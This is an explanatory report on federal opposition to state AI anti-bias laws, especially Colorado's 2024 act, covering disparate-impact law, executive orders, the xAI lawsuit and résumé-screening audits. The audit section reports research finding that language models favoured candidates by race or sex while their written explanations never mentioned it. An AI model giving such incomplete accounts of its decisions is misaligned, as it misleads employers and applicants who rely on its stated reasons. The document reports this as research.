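# The Trump administration and civil-rights groups on state AI anti-bias laws

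## Disparate-impact law and what Colorado required in 2024

Since 2025 the Trump administration has argued that state laws against algorithmic discrimination (discrimination that results from using AI systems) force ideology into those systems. Its main example is a 2024 Colorado law. Civil-rights groups answer that such laws apply ordinary anti-discrimination rules to decisions that firms now make with software.

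The dispute depends on an old legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Workers can bring either kind of claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on workplace bias, as the employment law firm Ogletree explains. An employer who turns women away from a warehouse job commits disparate treatment. An employer who requires every applicant to lift 50 kilograms, for a job in which nobody lifts more than 15, risks liability for disparate impact, even without intending to exclude women.

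### How a disparate-impact case runs

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements shut out black applicants more often than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as prohibiting "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment" as well as intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that courts later recognised the same theory under fair-housing and equal-credit laws.

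Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case that reaches trial now has three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives a useful account of them, though it is critical of such liability. The opinion comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law.

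1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer pleads business necessity. It must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win with a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that serves the employer's purpose about as well, with a smaller disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

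The first step requires workers to identify a "particular" practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that such figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the hiring practice that produced them. The Court also left workers with the burden of persuasion on whether the employer's justification held up. In 1991 Congress shifted that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to isolate a practice.

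Suppose a company buys a hiring tool that scores applications and decides who gets an interview. The tool advances 100 of 200 applicants from group A (50%) and 60 of 200 from group B (30%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6.

Federal agencies have long compared that ratio with 0.8. Under this four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Group B would have needed 80 successful applicants to meet that threshold. The rule is only a rule of thumb, and sample size also matters. With 200 applicants in each group, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. If the tool had advanced 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but it would be almost no evidence of disparate impact.

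Even in the large sample, a ratio of 0.6 is only the start of the inquiry. The company may be able to show that high scorers do the job better than low scorers. If so, the question becomes whether a tool with a smaller disparity would predict performance equally well. Suppose the tool deducts points for gaps in a work history, and an expert shows that a version without the deduction predicts performance equally well while advancing 88 applicants from group A and 72 from group B. The ratio rises to about 0.82, and the company interviews the same number of people. If the company refuses the change, it probably loses. If the scores predict performance and nobody can find such a version, the company may keep using the tool despite its ratio of 0.6.

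The company may not add points to group B's scores, because the 1991 act forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how an employer trying to avoid disparate-impact liability can commit disparate treatment. New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost. The pressure the administration complains of is therefore real. Employers can respond lawfully by redesigning or justifying the test, but under *Ricci* they may be liable if they act on the racial totals instead.

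The four-fifths rule has an uncertain future. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that the guidelines were "still in effect today" but declared them unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC said that its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission was at the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, plaintiffs' statisticians will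 still be able to compare selection rates in the same way.

### The 2024 act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the Colorado General Assembly's Senate Bill 24-205, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on May 17, 2024. The 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that materially affected a person's access to, or terms for, education, work, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. The hiring tool in the example would have qualified. Its vendor would have been a developer, the firm that builds or substantially modifies a system, and the company using it would have been a deployer.

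The act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people on the basis of a protected trait. Whereas Title VII lists five traits, the act named twelve, including age, disability, limited proficiency in English and veteran status, and also covered any other classification that state or federal law protects.

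What counted as algorithmic discrimination depended on the word "unlawful", which the act did not define. The act also contained no business-necessity defence of its own. The most natural reading is that Colorado took the test from existing discrimination law. Under Title VII, an impact is not unlawful if business necessity justifies it and no less discriminatory alternative would reduce it, so such an impact would not have been algorithmic discrimination either. On that reading, the act did not require equal selection rates, and nothing else in its text set a target ratio. But the act did not specify which body of law supplied the test for each trait and each kind of decision, and a firm's lawyers could fairly have objected to that.

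The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely to test for discrimination. It also excluded use solely to expand an applicant, customer or participant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This second exception makes it harder to describe the act as a plain extension of neutral rules, because it allowed a firm to use a system that treated people differently by race to widen its pool for those reasons but not for others. The exception applied only to expanding the pool, not to favouring one group when choosing from it. It also did not excuse anyone from Title VII, since the act left all other legal claims untouched.

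The act's central requirement was that developers and deployers take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. A firm that had taken such care would not have breached this duty merely because its tool turned out to discriminate. Firms that met the act's other requirements were presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

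Those other requirements were mostly paperwork. The vendor of the hiring tool would have had to give the employer a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations, and an account of how it had tested for discrimination. The employer would have had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have had to state the system's purpose, describe its data and performance measures, analyse any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and record the steps taken to mitigate it. The employer would have had to keep these records for three years after it stopped using the system.

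Applicants would have received notice before the decision that a high-risk system was involved. A rejected applicant was also entitled to:

- the principal reasons for the decision, including how far the system contributed and what data it processed;
- a chance to correct wrong personal data;
- an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

An employer that discovered its tool had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the state attorney general. Developers had a similar deadline and also had to warn the firms they knew were using the system.

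Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the assessments and the public website statement if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions. They still had to use reasonable care and give consumers the required notices. Insurers and banks subject to other, comparable rules counted as compliant.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it, but she could still sue under Title VII or Colorado's older discrimination law. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000. A firm had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

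Nobody ever had to comply with the 2024 act, because Colorado repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The act was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and some accounts wrongly say that it did. In August 2025 the legislature met in special session, failed to agree on a rewrite, and moved the date to June 30, 2026.

### Executive Order 14281 and the federal retreat

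While Colorado was arguing over when its act would take effect, the federal government turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the act. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, a written instruction to federal agencies published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability everywhere "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies had to "deprioritize" enforcement, review their pending cases within 45 days, and review existing consent judgments and injunctions within 90 days.

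The order says disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ in certain circumstances. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, replies that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. The coalition is right, because a difference in outcomes creates no liability until a plaintiff ties it to a particular practice, and the employer can then justify the practice. The order's other complaint, that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to count by race, has better support. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court kept the theory but insisted on safeguards, warning that without them it "might cause race to be used and considered in a pervasive way".

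Agencies have since carried out much of the order. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the 1964 act that covers recipients of federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026. Three weeks later the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action (Hinckley Allen, *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*). In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting the demographic reports, numbered EEO-1 to EEO-6, that employers and other organisations file about their workforces. Without these reports, investigators would have more difficulty finding disparities. By October the commission had also voted to drop its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

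The June opinion goes furthest because it tries to change what the statute means. It treats disparate impact as only a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. It presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and it requires an employer to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker must then offer an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account, and loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Under these rules, the invented hiring case would very likely end at the second step.

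That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company lost despite a finding that it had not meant to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test the day Title VII took effect. Even if so, the Court accepted the finding and held that lack of intent was no excuse. The office also relies on *Wards Cove* for its strict view of alternatives, although the 1991 act ties that concept to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Its point about cost does have an earlier source, a 1988 Supreme Court opinion that only a plurality of the justices joined.

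Neither the opinion nor the order can repeal disparate-impact liability under Title VII. That liability rests on an act of Congress, which only Congress can amend and only a court can strike down. Under Title VI, by contrast, disparate impact rested on agency regulations, so an agency could remove it. The president can decide what the government's own lawyers work on, but he cannot stop a worker who has filed a charge with the EEOC from suing, or tell the judge how to rule. The order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". The Daily Report's analysis for employers, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), advises them to keep monitoring for disparate impact because the liability will outlast the guidelines.

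The Supreme Court is the more serious threat to disparate-impact liability. In 2009 Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether such liability is compatible with equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against government discrimination. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII narrowed in the same way, which the Court has not yet done.

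Executive Order 14281 also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal authority preempts (displaces) state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. It did not mention AI or Colorado. The orders of July and December 2025 addressed AI, and Lattof (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Colorado's legislators, that the December order singled out Colorado.

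## July to December 2025: the White House calls anti-bias rules ideological

The administration developed its case against state AI laws between July and December 2025, in three official documents and one unsigned draft. The first two documents dealt mostly with chatbots and federal purchasing. By December, the administration had shifted its criticism to Colorado's rules for decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

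### The AI Action Plan and the July order

On July 23, 2025, the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, but following it gave firms part of a legal defence under Colorado's 2024 act, so a federal revision could have changed what counted as good practice in the state.

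The plan also says that AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", and it tells agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary grants. It says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws", but does not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. The passage names no state and does not single out anti-bias rules.

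President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the July order, on the same day. At the event he urged American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to theGrio's *Trump signs executive order targeting his latest DEI victim* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), argues more narrowly that developers who build ideology into a model make it less accurate. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in the images it generated. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

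Only the first example is plainly about accuracy, because it involves a historical fact that a model can get wrong. The second is about unequal treatment, and the third is about a model's values.

The order requires agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that satisfy two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating responses in favour of "dogmas such as DEI", and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle partly through disclosure, such as by showing the agency the model's standing instructions. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing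 the model.

These requirements apply to what federal agencies buy. The order says that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how models work in the private market. It imposes no duty on Colorado or on private employers that use hiring tools.

Civil-rights groups objected at once, also on grounds of accuracy. "There is no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference (2025), who divided AI into systems that discriminate and systems that work. This division is too simple, because in the order's first example an apparent effort to show diverse people produced inaccurate pictures. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) argued more carefully. It praised parts of the action plan, including its support for workforce training, but opposed the order because training data often reflects past discrimination and an uncorrected model will repeat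 it. On this view, debiasing helps achieve the accuracy that the administration says it wants.

Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, warned that the plan's edits to NIST's framework could stop developers from considering discriminatory harms. Venzke also warned that the plan's funding threat would discourage states from protecting people against biased tools in employment, education, healthcare and policing.

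### From chatbots to Colorado

In December 2025 National Review published *Eliminating Discriminatory and Woke State AI Laws*, an unsigned draft of another executive order. The draft combines the July order's complaint about DEI in chatbots with Executive Order 14281's complaint about disparate impact, and applies both to state law. It says Colorado's act "all but requires woke AI while criminalizing neutral AI".

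The draft objects to the 2024 act's exception for widening an applicant pool, which a critic can fairly call a preference. The rest of the description overstates the law. The act created no crimes, and its definition covered only "unlawful" impact. The draft wrongly implies that the act penalised every difference between groups when it says Colorado punishes differential impact "regardless of whether those outcomes are more meritocratic and fair".

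The draft would have ordered the attorney general to publish a list of state and local measures within 90 days. The list would have included measures that:

- define algorithmic discrimination by differences in outcome, without requiring evidence of intent;
- require or encourage firms to change AI systems to reduce statistical disparities;
- penalise firms for such disparities without evidence of intentional discrimination;
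- otherwise compel firms to consider race, sex or other protected traits in designing, training, testing or deploying AI.

States on the list would have faced a review of their federal funds, and lawsuits if they did not repeal the measures or stop enforcing them within 180 days. These criteria reach well beyond Colorado. A state that copied Title VII word for word and applied it to software would have qualified for the list, because Title VII has allowed liability without proof of intent since *Griggs*. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, would also have met the criteria on its face, because an auditor cannot compare groups without considering race and sex.

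The order Trump signed on December 11, 2025, is Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It drops the words "woke" and "DEI" and does not mention disparate-impact liability by name. Its main complaints are that fifty sets of state rules burden AI companies and that states increasingly require firms to "embed ideological bias within models". Its only example is Colorado's law, which, according to the order, "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. That phrase comes from Colorado's definition, but the order omits the definition's first word, "unlawful".

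The draft had accused Colorado of compelling discrimination, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The signed order accuses it of compelling falsehood. That change had a practical advantage for the administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, so a state law that forced firms to produce false results might be said to conflict with it. The December order built much of its machinery around that idea:

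- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs".
- States on that list were to lose access to certain broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
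- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require altered outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a proposal asking Congress to preempt conflicting state laws.

The proposal to Congress had to spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. The list did not include anti-discrimination rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the order, similarly separates child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

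### The civil-rights answer

Eight civil-rights organisations, including the NAACP and the National Urban League, replied in a joint statement published by the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, said that AI products inherit biases "baked into the data" used to train them, and that the order punishes states for protecting their residents. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference said that automated systems had already kept people from housing, healthcare and jobs they deserved.

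The groups see the state laws as applying old anti-discrimination rules to AI. In April the Lawyers' Committee had defended disparate-impact liability as a long-standing protection when discriminatory outcomes persist "even without explicit intent". By that reasoning, if a company may not use an unjustified test that screens out black applicants, it should not be allowed to give the same test through software.

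*Mobley v. Workday* supports the view that existing discrimination law already applies to software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped get him rejected for more than a hundred jobs. His claims rest on federal discrimination statutes, so they do not depend on a state AI law. In 2024 the court let disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

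The case complicates both sides' arguments. If Title VII already exposes a vendor to liability for unjustified disparate impact, then the "false results" objection applies to federal law as much as to Colorado's. But Colorado's defenders have to explain what the 2024 act would have added. Their best answer is that rejected applicants usually cannot see how a tool works, and the act's notices and statements of reasons would have made it easier to identify the practice that harmed them.

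The groups also argue that biased tools are often inaccurate. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC points to facial recognition that misidentifies people of colour more often than white people, and to translation software that has garbled statements in immigration proceedings. *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (Frazier, 2025) cites a study of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In such cases there is a right answer, so reducing the disparity means making the tool more accurate.

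Hiring and lending tools are different because they make predictions. Frazier, who directs the Lawyers' Committee's Digital Justice Initiative, argues that a prediction is neither true nor false when the tool makes it. If a tool rates a tenant a high risk for default, the rating cannot be proved right until the tenant stops paying. On this view, it makes little sense to accuse Colorado of falsifying outputs, and Frazier adds that nothing in the act required anyone to falsify them. The act required reasonable care, disclosure and a chance to appeal.

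This argument addresses the order's wording better than its substance. A single prediction may not be true or false yet, but a tool's accuracy can be measured over a thousand predictions. If 70% of the people who get a certain score from a tool go on to do the job well, the score is informative, and changing it for some of them would make it less so. Reasonable care might also lead a firm to change its tool in ways that change the outputs, even though the act doesn't explicitly require this. Whether that makes the results worse depends on why the groups' scores differ.

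### Testing the "false results" claim

The hypothetical hiring tool in the previous section advanced 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B. If it advanced 20 more applicants from group B, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

Suppose first that the scores predict performance equally well for both groups. Of the 60 people from group B above the cutoff, 42 would do the job well, or 70%. Of the 20 just below it, only 10 would. Advancing those 20 as well improves the ratio but makes the selection somewhat less accurate, because the share of good performers among group B's interviewees falls to 52 in 80, or 65%. If the employer did this by adding points to the 20 applicants' scores, the tool would overstate their 50% chance of success, and it would be fair to call those scores "false results".

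The law does not require this, however. Title VII forbids adding points by race or sex. Business necessity would probably excuse the employer from advancing the 20, provided nobody could find an equally good tool with a smaller disparity. The word "unlawful" most likely carried that defence into the 2024 act, in which case Colorado would not have required the employer to advance them either. The administration's claim holds only in its use of the word "may", since a cautious employer, unsure what the act meant, might have reduced the disparity anyway. That is a reasonable complaint about a vague statute, but it does not show that the statute compels falsehood.

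Suppose instead that gaps in a work history barely predict performance, and that the deduction for them kept out 20 people from group B who would otherwise have passed, and nobody from group A. These 20 would do as well as the 60 who got through, so 14 of them would be good performers. Removing the deduction still raises the ratio to 0.8, and the share of good performers stays at 70%. Because the deduction had made the scores misleading, the employer loses no accuracy by removing it.

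The case is harder when the measure of performance is biased. Many tools learn from past records such as managers' ratings. If managers marked group B down unfairly, a tool could predict the ratings very well and still be wrong about who does good work. Checking the tool against the same ratings would not reveal the problem.

Research suggests that firms can often, but not always, choose a less discriminatory model with little loss of accuracy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared models trained on publicly available data. The gap between the highest and lowest disparate impact was frequently about 20%, while the most and least accurate models usually differed by less than 5% in accuracy. The main exception was one type of model trained on mortgage data, where choosing the lowest disparity might reduce accuracy by about 5%. Commercial developers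 have more data, which would probably make their models more alike and leave less to gain from retraining.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports similarly mixed results. On one standard dataset, every search method reduced disparity by a statistically significant amount. Some of the reductions did not lower accuracy, but with other models accuracy fell. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, the reductions were not statistically significant. The paper also warns regulators that a firm searching in good faith will sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory on new data, so it may be unwise to punish firms for this.

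### What audits of résumé screeners find

The civil-rights statements mostly assume that hiring software favours white applicants. Older evidence supports this. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that match résumés to job descriptions, using more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons by race, and women's names in only 11.1% of the comparisons by gender.

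More recent language models often favour black and female candidates instead. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in their demographic signals and told them not to discriminate. The gaps were small in a bare test. When the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's name and its description of company culture, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the tests, racial and gender gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

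This bias was visible only in the comparison of outcomes, not in the models' written reasoning. In 63 cases where one model reversed its decision when the demographic signal changed, its explanation never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks largely removed the bias in open-source models by finding the internal signals that tracked race and gender and neutralising them. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and scores on a general-knowledge exam dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. That exam does not measure how well a model picks employees, so the effect on hiring accuracy remains unknown.

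Gao and colleagues ran a larger audit on fourteen models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with white-associated names for callbacks 2.12 percentage points more often than those with black-associated names. An earlier field experiment had found a 1.6-point gap among large employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points. The latest OpenAI model in the audit, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

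The direction of bias also depends on how researchers ask the question. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men when it had to answer yes or no. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an audit in which the same model scored women's résumés about 0.45 points higher than identical résumés from men. Walsh reports for the University of California on another study, in which ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced, and rated older men as more qualified.

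Not all hiring tools use language models. Stanford University (2026) describes research on Pymetrics, a company whose online games are meant to measure traits such as focus and generosity. The researchers examined how its algorithms had sorted real applicants and found bias against black and Asian applicants under the four-fifths rule. This is evidence of disparate impact, whereas the audits that change only an applicant's name test for disparate treatment.

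*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addressed a question closer to the December order's by testing whether models choose the better-qualified of two candidates. In each pair of résumés, one candidate had all of the other's qualifications plus one to three more relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so only 50% to 59% of the time when the candidates differed by one qualification, mostly because it declined to choose. The order's protection of "truthful outputs" assumes a level of accuracy that some of these tools lack.

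When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The models overrated people of different races and sexes at similar rates when one candidate was better qualified, so the preference showed mainly in ties. A screener that uses race to break near-ties still discriminates, and hiring pools contain many of them.

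These findings support the administration's complaint about ideology in AI more than its opponents acknowledge, but they do not support its complaint about Colorado. The 2024 act never took effect, so it is very unlikely to have caused the preference. Gao and colleagues suspect that the preference came from how developers tuned their models, which is closer to what the July order targeted. Colorado's ban on "unlawful differential treatment" would also have covered a tool that marked down white or male applicants, and the act would have required the tool's vendor to document how it had tested for discrimination. Under the draft order's last criterion, a state law that required such testing by race and sex would have gone on the attorney general's list.

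## 2026: the federal lawsuit and Colorado's replacement law

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop the 2024 act from taking effect on June 30. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. In May, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one. No court had ruled on the merits by then, and none appears to have since.

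### xAI's complaint

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has six counts: two under the First Amendment, two about interstate commerce, one for vagueness and one under the Equal Protection Clause.

The main free-speech argument is that designing a language model is a form of expression, like designing a video game or curating a social media feed. xAI said that it built Grok to seek the truth and that every method of reducing disparities would alter that design. One such method balances the training data, for instance by adding "she worked as an engineer" to data containing "he worked as an engineer". The company also argued that the act favoured a viewpoint, because it penalised some disparities but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

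This argument is weak for a tool that scores job applicants. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, not speech, even though it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A score that decides who gets an interview is closer to a hiring decision than to an essay. xAI has a better point about general-purpose models, because retraining Grok to screen applicants differently could also change its answers about history or politics.

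In its second free-speech count, xAI challenged the act's disclosure rules. It objected to having to describe how it mitigated "algorithmic discrimination" because it considered Colorado's definition of the term politically one-sided.

xAI also objected on interstate commerce grounds that the act covered decisions about Colorado residents wherever they were. If a healthcare company in another state used Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan, xAI could have been liable in Colorado. The company argued that the burden on interstate business far outweighed any local benefit.

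The vagueness count raised the questions of how the act's tests differed from existing discrimination law and whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. The first question is fair. The objection that "reasonable care" is undefined is less persuasive, since courts routinely apply that standard in negligence cases.

xAI described existing law in two incompatible ways. To show that the act went too far, it said that older statutes target intentional discrimination "with precision", whereas Colorado targeted "raw statistical imbalances". To show that the act added little, it said that Title VII and similar laws "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. The second description is closer to the truth, and it undercuts the claim that Colorado had invented a new orthodoxy.

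### The Justice Department's two counts

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies to be of general public importance. Congress wrote the provision to help the government fight segregation. The acting attorney general certified the Colorado case on April 24, Weiser did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion to intervene that day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

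The department's complaint has two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause. It has no preemption count, although some accounts say it also argued preemption. In the department's press release, one official repeated the December order's "false results" charge, and another, Harmeet Dhillon, denounced laws that "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026). The complaint's legal claim is closer to the unsigned draft order, which had accused Colorado of compelling discrimination.

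In the first count, the department argued that liability for disparities pushes firms to adjust outcomes by race or sex. Under the 2024 act, a deployer had to watch for risks of algorithmic discrimination and act on them before any court had found anything unlawful. The department argued that disparities will always turn up, so a cautious firm would remove them, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The complaint's example is a hiring tool that disadvantages white applicants. On the department's theory, an employer that noticed the gap would feel pressure to adjust the tool because of the applicants' race.

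The second count concerns the act's diversity exemption. The department says that with this exemption Colorado authorised a kind of discrimination it favoured while penalising other kinds.

### Does the theory hold?

The first count depends heavily on whether the word "unlawful" in the act's definition brought in existing law, including the business-necessity defence. If it did not, and statistics alone were enough to show discrimination, the only safe course would be to equalise outcomes across groups.

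It very probably did, since the word would otherwise add nothing. Governor Jared Polis's signing statement, which xAI quotes, gives the other side some support. He objected that the act regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". But Title VII has done that since *Griggs*, and the governor's reservations do not determine what the legislature enacted.

The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case. It warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, but accepted that housing authorities may be aware of race when they pursue their aims by race-neutral means. The case therefore helps the department only if the 2024 act lacked the safeguards the Court insisted on.

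Checking a tool for disparities does not by itself treat anyone differently. An auditor who finds that 50% of one group and 30% of another got interviews has not changed anyone's result. The employer's response may or may not be lawful. Removing an unjustified deduction for gaps in a work history applies one rule to everyone, even if a racial disparity led the employer to look for the flaw, whereas adding points to one group's scores treats individuals by race. In the department's example, an employer could likewise fix a tool that wrongly marked down white applicants without giving any of them a racial bonus. The example is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Colorado was imposing a left-wing ideology, because it assumes that the act protected white applicants too.

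*Ricci v. DeStefano* gives the department its best support on this count. New Haven lost because it threw out a promotion exam after seeing who had passed. An employer that re-ranks current applicants because of the racial totals runs the same risk. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Redesigning a tool before the next round of hiring fits that description. In its complaint, the department stresses corrections made "in ongoing use", where redesign and re-ranking are hardest to tell apart. However, the Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

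Legal scholars had argued over this problem before the lawsuit. Pauline Kim, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), read *Ricci* as allowing employers to audit an algorithm and revise it for future use. Richard Primus, in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), described one reading of the case that would invalidate disparate-impact law and another that objects only to remedies that take something from identifiable people, as New Haven's did. Most changes to a hiring tool before its next use would be permissible under that narrower reading.

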